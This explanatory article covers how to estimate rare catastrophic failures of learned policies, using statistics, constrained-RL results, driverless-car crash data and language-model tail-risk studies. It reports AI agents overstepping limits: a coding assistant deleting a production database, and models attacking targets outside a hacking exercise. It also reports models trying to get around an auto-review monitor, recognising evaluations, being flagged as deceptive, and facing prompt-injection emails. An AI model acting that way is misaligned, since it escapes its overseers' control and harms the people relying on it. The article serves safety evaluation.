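# Detecting rare catastrophic failures of learned policies that average scores miss

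## How can a policy score well on average and still fail catastrophically?

In machine learning, a policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. For example, a robot controller maps joint angles to motor commands, and a language model maps a text to a continuation. Developers usually judge a policy by its average score over a set of test runs, which is a reasonable guide to everyday performance but a poor guide to disasters that happen once in many thousands of runs. Some researchers try to find and measure these disasters before a policy is deployed, drawing heavily on reliability engineering and rare-event statistics.

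Older industries set explicit targets for rare catastrophic failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the testing of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software), which still centres on the average task success rate. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An average success rate counts that deletion the same as a badly formatted answer, as one failed task.

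### The basic terms

A rollout, or episode, is one run of a policy from its starting condition to its end. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing agents' failures, pairs each rollout with a checker program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge is whatever labels the rollout, which can be a program like this one, a person or another model. The failure event is the precisely stated set of outcomes that count as a catastrophic failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) counted a failure if the head of a simulated humanoid whose task was to stand dropped below 0.7 metres, or if a simulated racing car hit a wall.

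The failure probability is the chance that one rollout from starting conditions drawn from a stated distribution ends in the failure event. Uesato and colleagues write X for the starting condition, Z for everything random that happens afterwards, and c(X, Z) for an indicator that equals 1 if the rollout fails and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then p = E[c(X, Z)], the average of the indicator over X and Z.

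This number describes a policy over all the runs it might make, so even an operator who knows the failure rate exactly can't tell from it whether the current run is going wrong. A run-time alarm monitors one rollout in progress and flags it if it seems to be failing. The alarm can work well even if the operator doesn't know how often the policy fails. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for robot arms.

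### Two policies with the same average

Suppose policy A scores 99 in every rollout, while policy B scores 100 in 999 rollouts out of 1,000 and −900 in the remaining one. B's mean is (999 × 100 − 900) / 1,000 = 99, the same as A's, so ranking the policies by their true means gives no reason to prefer either.

Testers do not know the true mean, so they estimate it by averaging the scores from, say, 100 rollouts. B has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of completing all 100 without failing, in which case its average is 100 and it looks better than A. If B fails once, its average drops to 90 and it looks much worse than A. A test of this size cannot produce B's true mean, because the only possible averages are 100, 90, 80 and so on.

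There are two separate problems here. Many slightly better runs offset one disaster in the true mean, and the test usually contains no disaster at all. Making the failure worse fixes only the first problem. If B scores −100,000 when it fails, its true mean falls to −0.1, which is low enough to reject B, but a test of 100 rollouts still gives a perfect 100 nine times out of ten. Uesato and colleagues describe a car company in this position. If one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, any driving policy that crashes more than once per 100 million miles does more harm than good on average, but ordinary test-driving would need at least that many miles to show it.

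In experiments on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with a limit on the average amount of unwanted behaviour, *BCPPO* (2026) reports that 18 of 175 trained policies met the limit on average, but the average of their worst runs exceeded it. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still get a respectable score if violations were averaged in.

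### Rare conditions and rare outputs

A policy can have a failure probability of one in 10,000 in two ways. It may fail every time from one starting condition in 10,000, or its own randomness may produce a disastrous output once in 10,000 attempts, whatever the starting condition. Language models normally pick each token (a word or piece of a word) by weighted chance, so the same question can produce thousands of different answers. Xu and colleagues describe both causes in robots, which can fail because of an unlucky draw from the policy's distribution of possible actions or because they encounter observations unlike anything in the training data.

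In the notation of Uesato and colleagues, f(x) is the probability of failure given the starting condition x, and the overall failure probability p is the average of f over all conditions. p is 0.0001 if the policy always fails on one in ten thousand conditions and never fails on the rest, but also if it fails with probability 0.0001 on every condition.

A tester who draws a new condition for every run will see the same failure rate whether the failures come from rare conditions or rare outputs. The difference matters when the tester has a fixed set of conditions and must decide what to repeat. If the failures come from rare conditions, rerunning a scenario the policy has already handled is wasted effort, so every run should use a new scenario. Finding failures that come from rare outputs requires asking the same question thousands of times, because one answer to each of 300 carefully chosen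 questions will almost certainly miss the problem.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing only one answer per request misses. They gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained language models. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next token, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers.

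| Model | Harmful single answer (share of requests) | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B are hard to tell apart on single answers. Over 10,000 answers they are far apart.

Most real failures mix the two kinds of rarity. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to provoke a harmful answer, and estimated the probability of harm for every version. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% for the original wording to 45% for the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but harmful answers did appear sooner when they sampled directly from the rewordings with the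 highest estimates. Testers can therefore learn little about a close paraphrase from thousands of answers to one wording, and testing for real-world use requires both varying the inputs and repeating them.

### What scale does

If a policy fails on average once per million uses, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The chance is not 100% because some batches of a million contain two or three failures and others contain none. After three million uses, it rises to about 95%. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers for one day's traffic but approximate the chance by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, which works only when the product is well below one. They put language model traffic on the order of a billion queries a day, and at that volume the same rate would produce roughly a thousand failures daily.

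The 63% figure is correct only if uses are independent, and they may not be if they share a rare condition. Suppose the million uses fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, every use in a group shares the same condition, and one condition in a million makes the policy fail every time. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of seeing any failure drops to about 0.1%, and if one use fails, all 1,000 in its group fail.

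Repetition also gives the judge more chances to err. In the 10,000-answer experiment, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit for about 63% of requests, which is close to the Qwen2.5-7B figure. The Olmo-3-7B result is evidence against an error rate that high. The same judge checked as many Olmo answers and flagged at least one for only 17.9% of requests, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about one in 50,000 if its errors were spread evenly. It might err more often on another model's style of answer. The jump from 1.6% to 74% is probably mostly real, but a count of requests with "at least one" harmful answer is much more sensitive to judge errors than an average rate is.

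Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a system typically spends more time in deployment than in training, so a constant failure probability can be low enough that no failure appears during training but high enough that one is likely eventually. If a policy fails once per million uses, 100,000 test rollouts will show no failures about 90% of the time, but ten million uses will produce ten failures on average. The paper makes this point about systems that might deliberately hide bad behaviour, but the same arithmetic applies to unintentional failures.

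### Why training leaves rare failures in place

Training can leave rare catastrophic failures in place because the training signal against them weakens as they become rarer. Most training maximises expected reward by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise that reward fastest. In the simplest case, one adjustable number z sets the failure probability through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Expected reward is then 1 − p, and its derivative with respect to z has size p(1 − p). That size is 0.09 when the policy fails one time in ten and about 0.0001, some 900 times smaller, when it fails one time in 10,000.

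In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for the usual kind of policy, including language models, the gradient shrinks as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, at least in proportion to the probability left on the others. They wanted to explain why some models get stuck giving up on every task, but the result applies equally to a policy that nearly always succeeds.

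*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) finds that an input contributes almost nothing to the expected gradient when the reward hardly varies across the policy's answers to it, whether those answers are good or bad. This applies to both kinds of rare failure. The reward hardly varies on an ordinary input where one answer in 10,000 is bad. It does not vary at all on a rare input where the policy always fails, so training has no better answer to reinforce even when that input comes up.

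A heavy penalty for failure strengthens the expected gradient, but estimates of it from sampled rollouts remain unreliable. If a failure scores −K instead of 0, the expected gradient becomes (1 + K)p(1 − p), and a K of around 1/p restores it. Policy B is already in this situation, since its good and bad scores differ by 1,000 and its failure probability is one in 1,000. About nine in ten batches of 100 rollouts contain no failure and so no information about it, and most of the rest contain a single failure, which produces one very large correction.

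Uesato and colleagues' humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. At that final rate, the training run would have contained fewer than three falls. They also tested 50 versions of the agent saved at different points in training and found that reliability rose and fell instead of improving steadily, which fits the idea that training was doing little to reduce failures by then. This evidence is weak because they ran each version 160,000 times, so the better ones would have fallen only once or twice, and some of the variation must be due to chance. The racing car provides stronger evidence, since its failure probability dropped about twentyfold when they trained it on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test.

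Capping the average cost of bad behaviour does not solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) observe in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the standard method adjusts its penalty according to how far the average cost exceeds the cap. Two policies with the same average therefore get the same adjustment, even if one concentrates its cost in a few terrible runs.

### What a failure probability refers to

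The claim that a policy "fails once in a million" can be checked only if it specifies the model, the distribution of inputs and the test for catastrophe, because the failure rate depends on all three. The Alignment Research Center writes this rate as P(C(M(x))), where M is the model, x is an input drawn from the distribution D, and C is a "catastrophe detector" that classifies the model's output as catastrophic or not.

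The rewording experiment shows how much depends on D. M has to include how the system picks its outputs. Uesato and colleagues roughly halved their racing car's failure probability by making it take its most probable action instead of sampling one, without changing the network. Rollout length also matters, because failure rate per mile and failure rate per journey are different quantities.

As for C, researchers define "catastrophic" differently. The Alignment Research Center reserves it for behaviour that must never occur, and excludes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, which it calls undesirable. Uesato and colleagues use a car crash as their standard example of a catastrophe. Both definitions are defensible, but the resulting failure rates aren't comparable. Rates also depend on the threshold for counting a failure. The judge in the 10,000-answer experiment scores each answer from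 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 1.0 would define a rarer event.

A judge can miss real failures or flag harmless rollouts. The Alignment Research Center worries that a weak model checking a stronger one may be unable to recognise certain harmful actions, in which case the estimate omits them no matter how many rollouts are used. False alarms inflate the estimate, especially when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless rollout in 100,000, ten of every eleven flagged rollouts are mistakes, and the measured rate is eleven times the true rate.

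The input distribution D is probably the hardest choice, because nobody can sample from the true distribution of future conditions. The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the distribution by adding noise to the training inputs. In the extreme case, every possible input would be equally likely. The distribution would then include any catastrophic inputs that exist, but users might never send many of them.

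## How many trials does it take to see a rare failure or rule it out?

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is plain Monte Carlo, which means running the policy n times under ordinary conditions and dividing the number of failures by n. It requires no theory about how the policy fails, but measuring a failure probability of one in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about ten million rollouts.

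### Precision comes from failures, not rollouts

Each rollout scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a single score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The relative error is the square root of that variance divided by p:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive this formula for relative error for engineering problems such as a bridge failing in an earthquake. With p = 0.00001, a relative error of 0.1 requires n ≈ 10,000,000. For small p the formula simplifies to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10% and four give 50%, however many rollouts it took to find them. For the humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes, a relative error of 10% would take about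 11 million episodes.

A relative error of 10% means the estimate lands within 10% of the truth only about two times in three. Landing that close 19 times in 20 takes about 384 failures, or 38 million rollouts at p = 0.00001. These figures assume the estimate follows a bell curve. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a more cautious formula that drops this assumption and requires 200 million rollouts. Under either formula, a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many rollouts.

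This method takes many trials, but it is robust. Beck and Zuev point out that its accuracy does not depend on how many uncertain inputs the system has or on how irregular the set of failing inputs is. For a given overall failure rate, it therefore needs no more trials when there are ten thousand unrelated kinds of failure than when there is one.

### When the count is zero

Testers do not know the true failure rate p, so they use the observed rate in the standard error formula. If a test has no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero however few rollouts were run, which wrongly implies that the policy is certain never to fail.

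A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure probability p. If the n rollouts are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p that makes this chance 5%, because a clean test would be even less likely at any higher p. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

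If a policy fails with probability p, a tester needs about 3/p rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a failure probability of one in 100,000, that is 300,000 rollouts. Measuring the failure rate to 10% precision takes about 33 times as many. Demonstrating the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours by testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error.

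When a test produces a few failures, the standard confidence interval for the failure probability p is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. After k failures in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the p at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the p at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance. When failures are rare, both limits are almost exactly proportional to 1/n for a given k.

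| Failures seen | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7/n |
| 1 | 0.025/n | 5.6/n |
| 2 | 0.24/n | 7.2/n |
| 3 | 0.62/n | 8.8/n |
| 10 | 4.8/n | 18.4/n |
| 100 | 81/n | 122/n |

The first row has 3.7 instead of 3 because half of the two-sided interval's 5% error probability goes to a lower limit, which is unnecessary for a test with no failures. After a single failure, the true rate could plausibly be 40 times lower than the observed one or more than five times higher.

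### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure probability p seemed before the test, and updates it with the observed failure count. Beck and Zuev use a uniform prior, under which every p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After k failures in n rollouts, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). If k is zero, this distribution's 95% upper limit is again about 3/n, its mean is 1/(n + 2), and its most probable value is zero.

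The uniform prior is a strange choice for a well-trained policy because it implies a 99.9% chance that the policy fails more than once per 1,000 rollouts. Another option is a prior that treats each tenfold range of failure rates between one in a billion and 1 as equally likely. After 2,800 clean rollouts, this prior gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.016%, compared with 0.11% under the uniform prior. If the range starts at one in a million instead, the limit is 0.032%.

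A policy that fails once in 100,000 rollouts has a 97% chance of completing 2,800 rollouts without a failure, and one that fails once in a billion has a chance of nearly 100%. Seeing no failures in 2,800 rollouts therefore gives almost no reason to favour either rate over the other. In general, n rollouts without a failure rule out only failure rates well above 1/n, and the tester's beliefs about how likely the lower rates are relative to each other stay roughly the same.

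### The zeros that developers publish

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, warn that "zero is not a rate". For example, they cite a study of training against scheming that found no "misgrading", the misbehaviour under test, in 2,800 rollouts of a specially trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the misgrading rate at 0.11%. By contrast, they report that OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.17% of the o1 model's answers to 100,000 prompts as deceptive, or about 170 answers, which is enough to estimate the flag rate with a relative error of about 8%.

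OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether an agent tries to get around auto-review, a second model that blocks commands it judges unsafe. The test starts just after a block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of rollouts and GPT-6 Astra in none. The accompanying text doesn't give the number of rollouts, but it reports that Sol exploited gaps in the set-up 0.3% of the time, and a rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 rollouts. If Astra had at least as many, the upper limit on its rate of attempts is about 1% or lower.

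In a larger test in the same document, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had both models redo the last turn of each, and used an automated monitor to grade misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Neither model received a 4, the grade for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Each model's rate of such flags is therefore probably below one in 18,000, but the result gives no indication of which rate is lower. Astra received 34 flags of grade 3 or above and Sol received 73. The exact confidence intervals for these rates are 0.043% to 0.088% for Astra and 0.106% to 0.169% for Sol. They do not overlap, so the test does show that Astra has the lower rate of flags at grade 3 and above.

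Reichherzer and colleagues faced the ranking problem when testing a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training it to compare secret passwords safely. The model failed if it used an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Each version typically had no failures in 2,000 rollouts, so the upper limit on the failure rate was about 0.15% for both, and the researchers could not tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand rollouts in total to confirm that it had.

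Ranking two models by failure rate requires at least one of them to fail. If one model has no failures in 20,000 rollouts and another has none in 2,000, the first has a tenth of the upper limit on its failure rate, but only because it was tested more. If two models fail equally often and get the same number of rollouts, each failure is equally likely to come from either. The chance that the first five all come from one particular model is then 1 in 32, so 5 failures against 0 is about the smallest result that counts as evidence of a difference.

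### Counting failures in deployment

Deployment produces the largest trial counts, and driverless taxis are the best-documented example. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study of how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety is the classic pessimistic treatment. Its reasoning can be reconstructed from the human accident rate that Arief and colleagues use, about 1.5 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a car matches that rate would take 200 million miles without an accident. Showing that it is 20% better than human drivers would take far more miles. Over 3.6 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 accidents and the better car about 43, a difference that would be statistically significant only about half the time.

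Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million more than Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March. The company estimates that it had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or 95% fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58.

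Waymo calculates intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, the equivalent of the exact binomial interval for events per mile. For three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the interval is 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles. Even the upper limit is about 85% below the human benchmark of 21. Waymo does the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check. It counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the severity. If two such reports arrived late, the count would rise to five and the upper limit to 4.3, still far below the benchmark.

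Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. The figure of 1.5 per 100 million miles is so far below Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes that it presumably refers to fatal ones. If there were no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit would be 1.1 per 100 million, just below the human rate. A single fatal crash would raise it to 1.7, above the human rate. The old pessimism therefore still holds for deaths, though it was wrong about serious injuries, which are much more common and where the improvement was very large.

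Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three areas, meaning it observed none there. Some of these zeros are much stronger evidence of a low crash rate than others. The table applies the rule of three to each, with rates per 100 million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit after zero serious crashes | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 4.5 | 15 |
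| Austin | 21.1 million | 14 | 17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 35 | 22 |

By this measure, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, they could be 50% more dangerous than human drivers and still have a reasonable chance of a clean record so far. Waymo (2025) had earlier recorded no reported crashes of any severity in Atlanta, and left the city out of its comparisons because the cars had driven too few miles there.

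### What breaks the arithmetic

All these limits assume independent rollouts. OpenAI sent 16,600 malicious emails to its "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, and saw no successful attacks. If each email is an independent trial, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.018%. But the emails arrived in 100 rollouts, each with one agent receiving 166 emails. If attacks in the same rollout tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is closer to 100 and the limit is closer to 3%. Nobody can tell from these results which limit is nearer the truth, because measuring how strongly failures cluster requires observing some. The effective number of trials may even be below 100, since a single attacking model wrote all the emails.

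A count is also less meaningful if the policy changes during it. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. The combined rate is an average over versions, weighted by the distance each one drove, so a new release could be worse without changing the average much. Even if a single version had driven all of the roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026 without a serious crash, the upper limit on its serious crash rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, almost twice the limit for the whole record.

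The last assumption is that the test resembles deployment. According to DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an upper limit on the failure rate holds only if the simulator is realistic and the tester has chosen the right distribution of operating conditions. Small changes to a test can have large effects, as with the reworded harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. According to OpenAI, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The exact interval for 2 in 500 is 0.05% to 1.4%, far below the 12% observed with the other wording.

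Language models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the rates themselves. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning suggested it recognised a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags than Sol. However, this check catches only the suspicions that a model writes down.

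## Which summary measures show the worst outcomes?

A failure count gives every failure equal weight. Many rollouts also end with a numerical cost or score, which testers can use to describe how bad the worst rollouts are. The definitions below use costs, where higher is worse. For scores, the worst outcomes are the lowest.

### Five measures

The simplest measure is the failure rate, which is the share of rollouts whose cost exceeds a stated limit. A quantile instead fixes the share and gives the corresponding cost. The 90% quantile, which financial analysts call the value at risk, is the smallest cost that at least 90% of rollouts do not exceed. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of a stated worst fraction of rollouts, such as the worst tenth.

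Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, but the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is 100. The 90% quantile is 0, because 90 episodes have a cost no higher than that, and it would still be 0 if each of the other ten had a cost of a million. If one more of the 100 episodes had a cost of 100, the quantile would rise from 0 to 100 and the mean only from 10 to 11.

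The formal definition of CVaR is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where C is the cost of a rollout, α is the worst fraction (0.1 for the worst tenth) and F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of C. The formula averages all the quantiles in the tail. To estimate it from 100 rollouts, a tester sorts the costs from lowest to highest and averages the last ten:

estimated CVaR₀.₁ = (C₍₉₁₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎)/10

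Sometimes the cutoff for the tail falls among rollouts with the same score. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 4% of rollouts score 0, 8% score 0.5 and the rest score 1. The worst 10% then consists of the 4% that score 0 and enough of the 0.5s to make up the other 6%, so its average is 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.3.

CVaR distinguishes policies A and B, whose true means are both 99. A's CVaR is 99 at every level. B has one disaster in 1,000 rollouts, so it averages 90 over its worst tenth and −900 over its worst thousandth.

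Some common measures of consistency leave out the tail by design. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) compares training runs using the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results. Because this range excludes the extremes, the paper also computes CVaR over repeated rollouts of the finished policy.

The worst observed outcome is easy to report, but for the same policy it tends to be worse in tests with more rollouts. A failure that happens once in 10,000 rollouts on average will appear in about 1% of tests with 100 rollouts and about 63% of tests with 10,000.

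The last measure is the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, this chance is qᵏ. A policy with a 99% success rate has only about a 37% chance of succeeding in all of 100 attempts, and it would need a success rate of about 99.99% to raise that chance to 99%. The 37% figure holds when every attempt carries the same risk. If the policy instead always fails on 1% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, a user who repeats one randomly chosen task 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing 100 successes.

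### Policies that meet an average budget

Tetteh and Fleming trained policies to keep the average cost of an episode within a budget, then measured how far the worst episodes exceeded it. In their three navigation tasks, a simulated robot has to reach goals or buttons while avoiding hazards. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps. Each safety violation adds to the episode's cost, and the budget is 25.

They used five standard algorithms. Three are "Lagrangian" versions of SAC, TRPO and PPO, which means they add an adjustable penalty for cost to these general-purpose methods. The other two are CPO and FOCOPS. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. The policies took their average action instead of sampling one, so the results exclude failures caused by an unlucky sample. The return in the table is the total reward for doing the task.

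| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
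| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on average, so the mean would have been enough to reveal those failures. Only CPO met the budget on average but exceeded it in the worst tenth, with a mean of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139. The worst tenth contributed about 14 of the 19 points, and the other episodes averaged less than 6. CPO also did little of the task, earning about a ninth of the return of the best three algorithms.

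A more capable policy in the same work probably shows the same pattern. With a single hazard on PointGoal1, it earned a return of 27.9 and stayed within the cost budget of 25 in 90 of 100 episodes, but its ten worst episodes had an average cost of 40.9. Even if the other 90 had all used the full budget, the mean cost would have been only 26.6. The true mean was almost certainly below 25, so the policy would have met a limit of 25 on mean cost but exceeded the same limit on average cost in the worst 10% of episodes.

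These results rest on few training runs. The 18.2 comes from a single run, and only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms. Each run's tail average is based on ten episodes. Training runs can also differ widely. In a later experiment with a running robot, three runs of SAC-Lagrangian had an average worst-tenth cost of 597, with a standard deviation of 425. The table is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm is safest, but better evidence that these algorithms have large cost tails on these tasks, since every row is more than four times over budget.

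### Why some tails are easier to control

If costs are never negative, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes cannot exceed ten times the mean, because the total cost of those episodes cannot exceed the total for all episodes. On a task called PointPush1, one policy had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204. Allowing for rounding, that is the maximum, so practically all of the policy's cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

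By the same limit, a policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less must have a worst-tenth average of 25 or less, so one crude remedy is to lower the training target to 2.5. Tetteh and Fleming tried a milder version on two locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots run or hop and incur a cost for each step above a speed limit. Lowering the target from 25 to 10 or 5 produced policies with safe tails in three of the four combinations of algorithm and task, with one training run for each setting.

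Navigation was much harder. Thirty-eight training runs on two tasks tested four stricter kinds of constraint, including penalties based on CVaR. As the penalties grew, the policies stopped doing the task, but their tail costs stayed far over budget. On PointGoal1, the worst-tenth cost remained above about 130.

They then tested their own method, OQ-SAC, on four locomotion tasks and four navigation tasks. It penalises the predicted worst costs while encouraging the policy to explore promising actions. On three locomotion tasks, the tail was within budget in every training run. On the fourth, it was within budget in four of five runs, and the remaining run reached 28.3. On the navigation tasks, OQ-SAC and the two standard algorithms they compared it with all had unsafe tails, with worst-tenth costs ranging from 76 to 475.

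Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that the tail can be controlled only if episodes that are both safe and productive are common. A running robot can stay below a speed limit and still cover ground, and OQ-SAC kept all 200 test episodes within budget on one such task. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe and had a high return. The explanation is plausible, but the tasks with controllable tails all involved locomotion and the rest all involved navigation, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. The method probably matters less than the task, since simplified versions of OQ-SAC also had safe tails on the two locomotion tasks where they were tested.

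### Spending a test budget on the tail

Estimating CVaR from complete rollouts is inefficient because most rollouts spend little time in the situations that lead to the worst outcomes. Bourigault and colleagues propose a more efficient method, tail-influence sampling, for cases where the tester can restart a simulator from any state, apply a chosen action and sample what happens next. The method is used to choose which state-action pairs to sample most.

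The tester begins with a short pilot that samples every pair equally often, and builds a rough model of the task from the results. From this model, the tester calculates how much each possible outcome at a pair would shift the CVaR estimate. The standard deviation of that shift for pair g is σ_g. It is large only if the outcome is hard to predict and the differences affect the worst rollouts. If the tester then takes n_g new samples of each pair, the expected squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately

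Σ σ_g²/n_g

For a fixed total number of samples, this sum is smallest when n_g is proportional to σ_g. If two pairs have σ_g values of 1 and 3, the first should get a quarter of the samples and the second three quarters. The method also spreads a small share of the samples evenly, in case the pilot was wrong. The tester combines the new samples into an estimate of the full range of scores and calculates CVaR from it.

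Bourigault and colleagues tested this on CliffWalking, a standard task in which an agent crosses a slippery grid beside a cliff. With 400 samples per pair, the mean squared error was 76% lower than with complete rollouts using the same number of simulated steps, and 41% lower than when they sampled pairs according to how often the policy visits them. Choosing samples by their effect on the mean score, with everything else unchanged, already reduced the error by 71%, so most of the advantage over complete rollouts does not come from targeting the tail.

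Tail-influence sampling can perform poorly when a short pilot misses the rare outcome that makes a pair important. In one test with ten pairs, each pair had a bad outcome with probability 1 in 100. A pilot with 40 samples per pair misses that outcome at any given pair 67% of the time, and one with 101 samples misses it 36% of the time. The method then takes few further samples from that pair because the pair appears not to affect the tail. Its error in this test was four to five times that of equal sampling, although equal sampling was the best possible choice here. When only one of the ten pairs affected the tail, the method's error was about a fifth of that of equal sampling.

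The same problem appeared in simulations built from recorded language model responses, in which a model answers an exam question and then reviews its answer five times. For two of six models, the method did worse than equal sampling. Bourigault and colleagues therefore recommend an "anchored" version, which averages the tail-based allocation with one based on how often the policy visits each pair. For all six models, its error was less than a tenth of equal sampling's, but complete rollouts came fairly close and did slightly better for one model.

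These experiments concern the worst tenth of outcomes. If the important outcome happens once in 10,000 samples, a pilot with 101 samples per pair will miss it 99% of the time, so the method is unlikely to help with such rare catastrophes unless the tester already knows where to look.

### Failures much rarer than the tail

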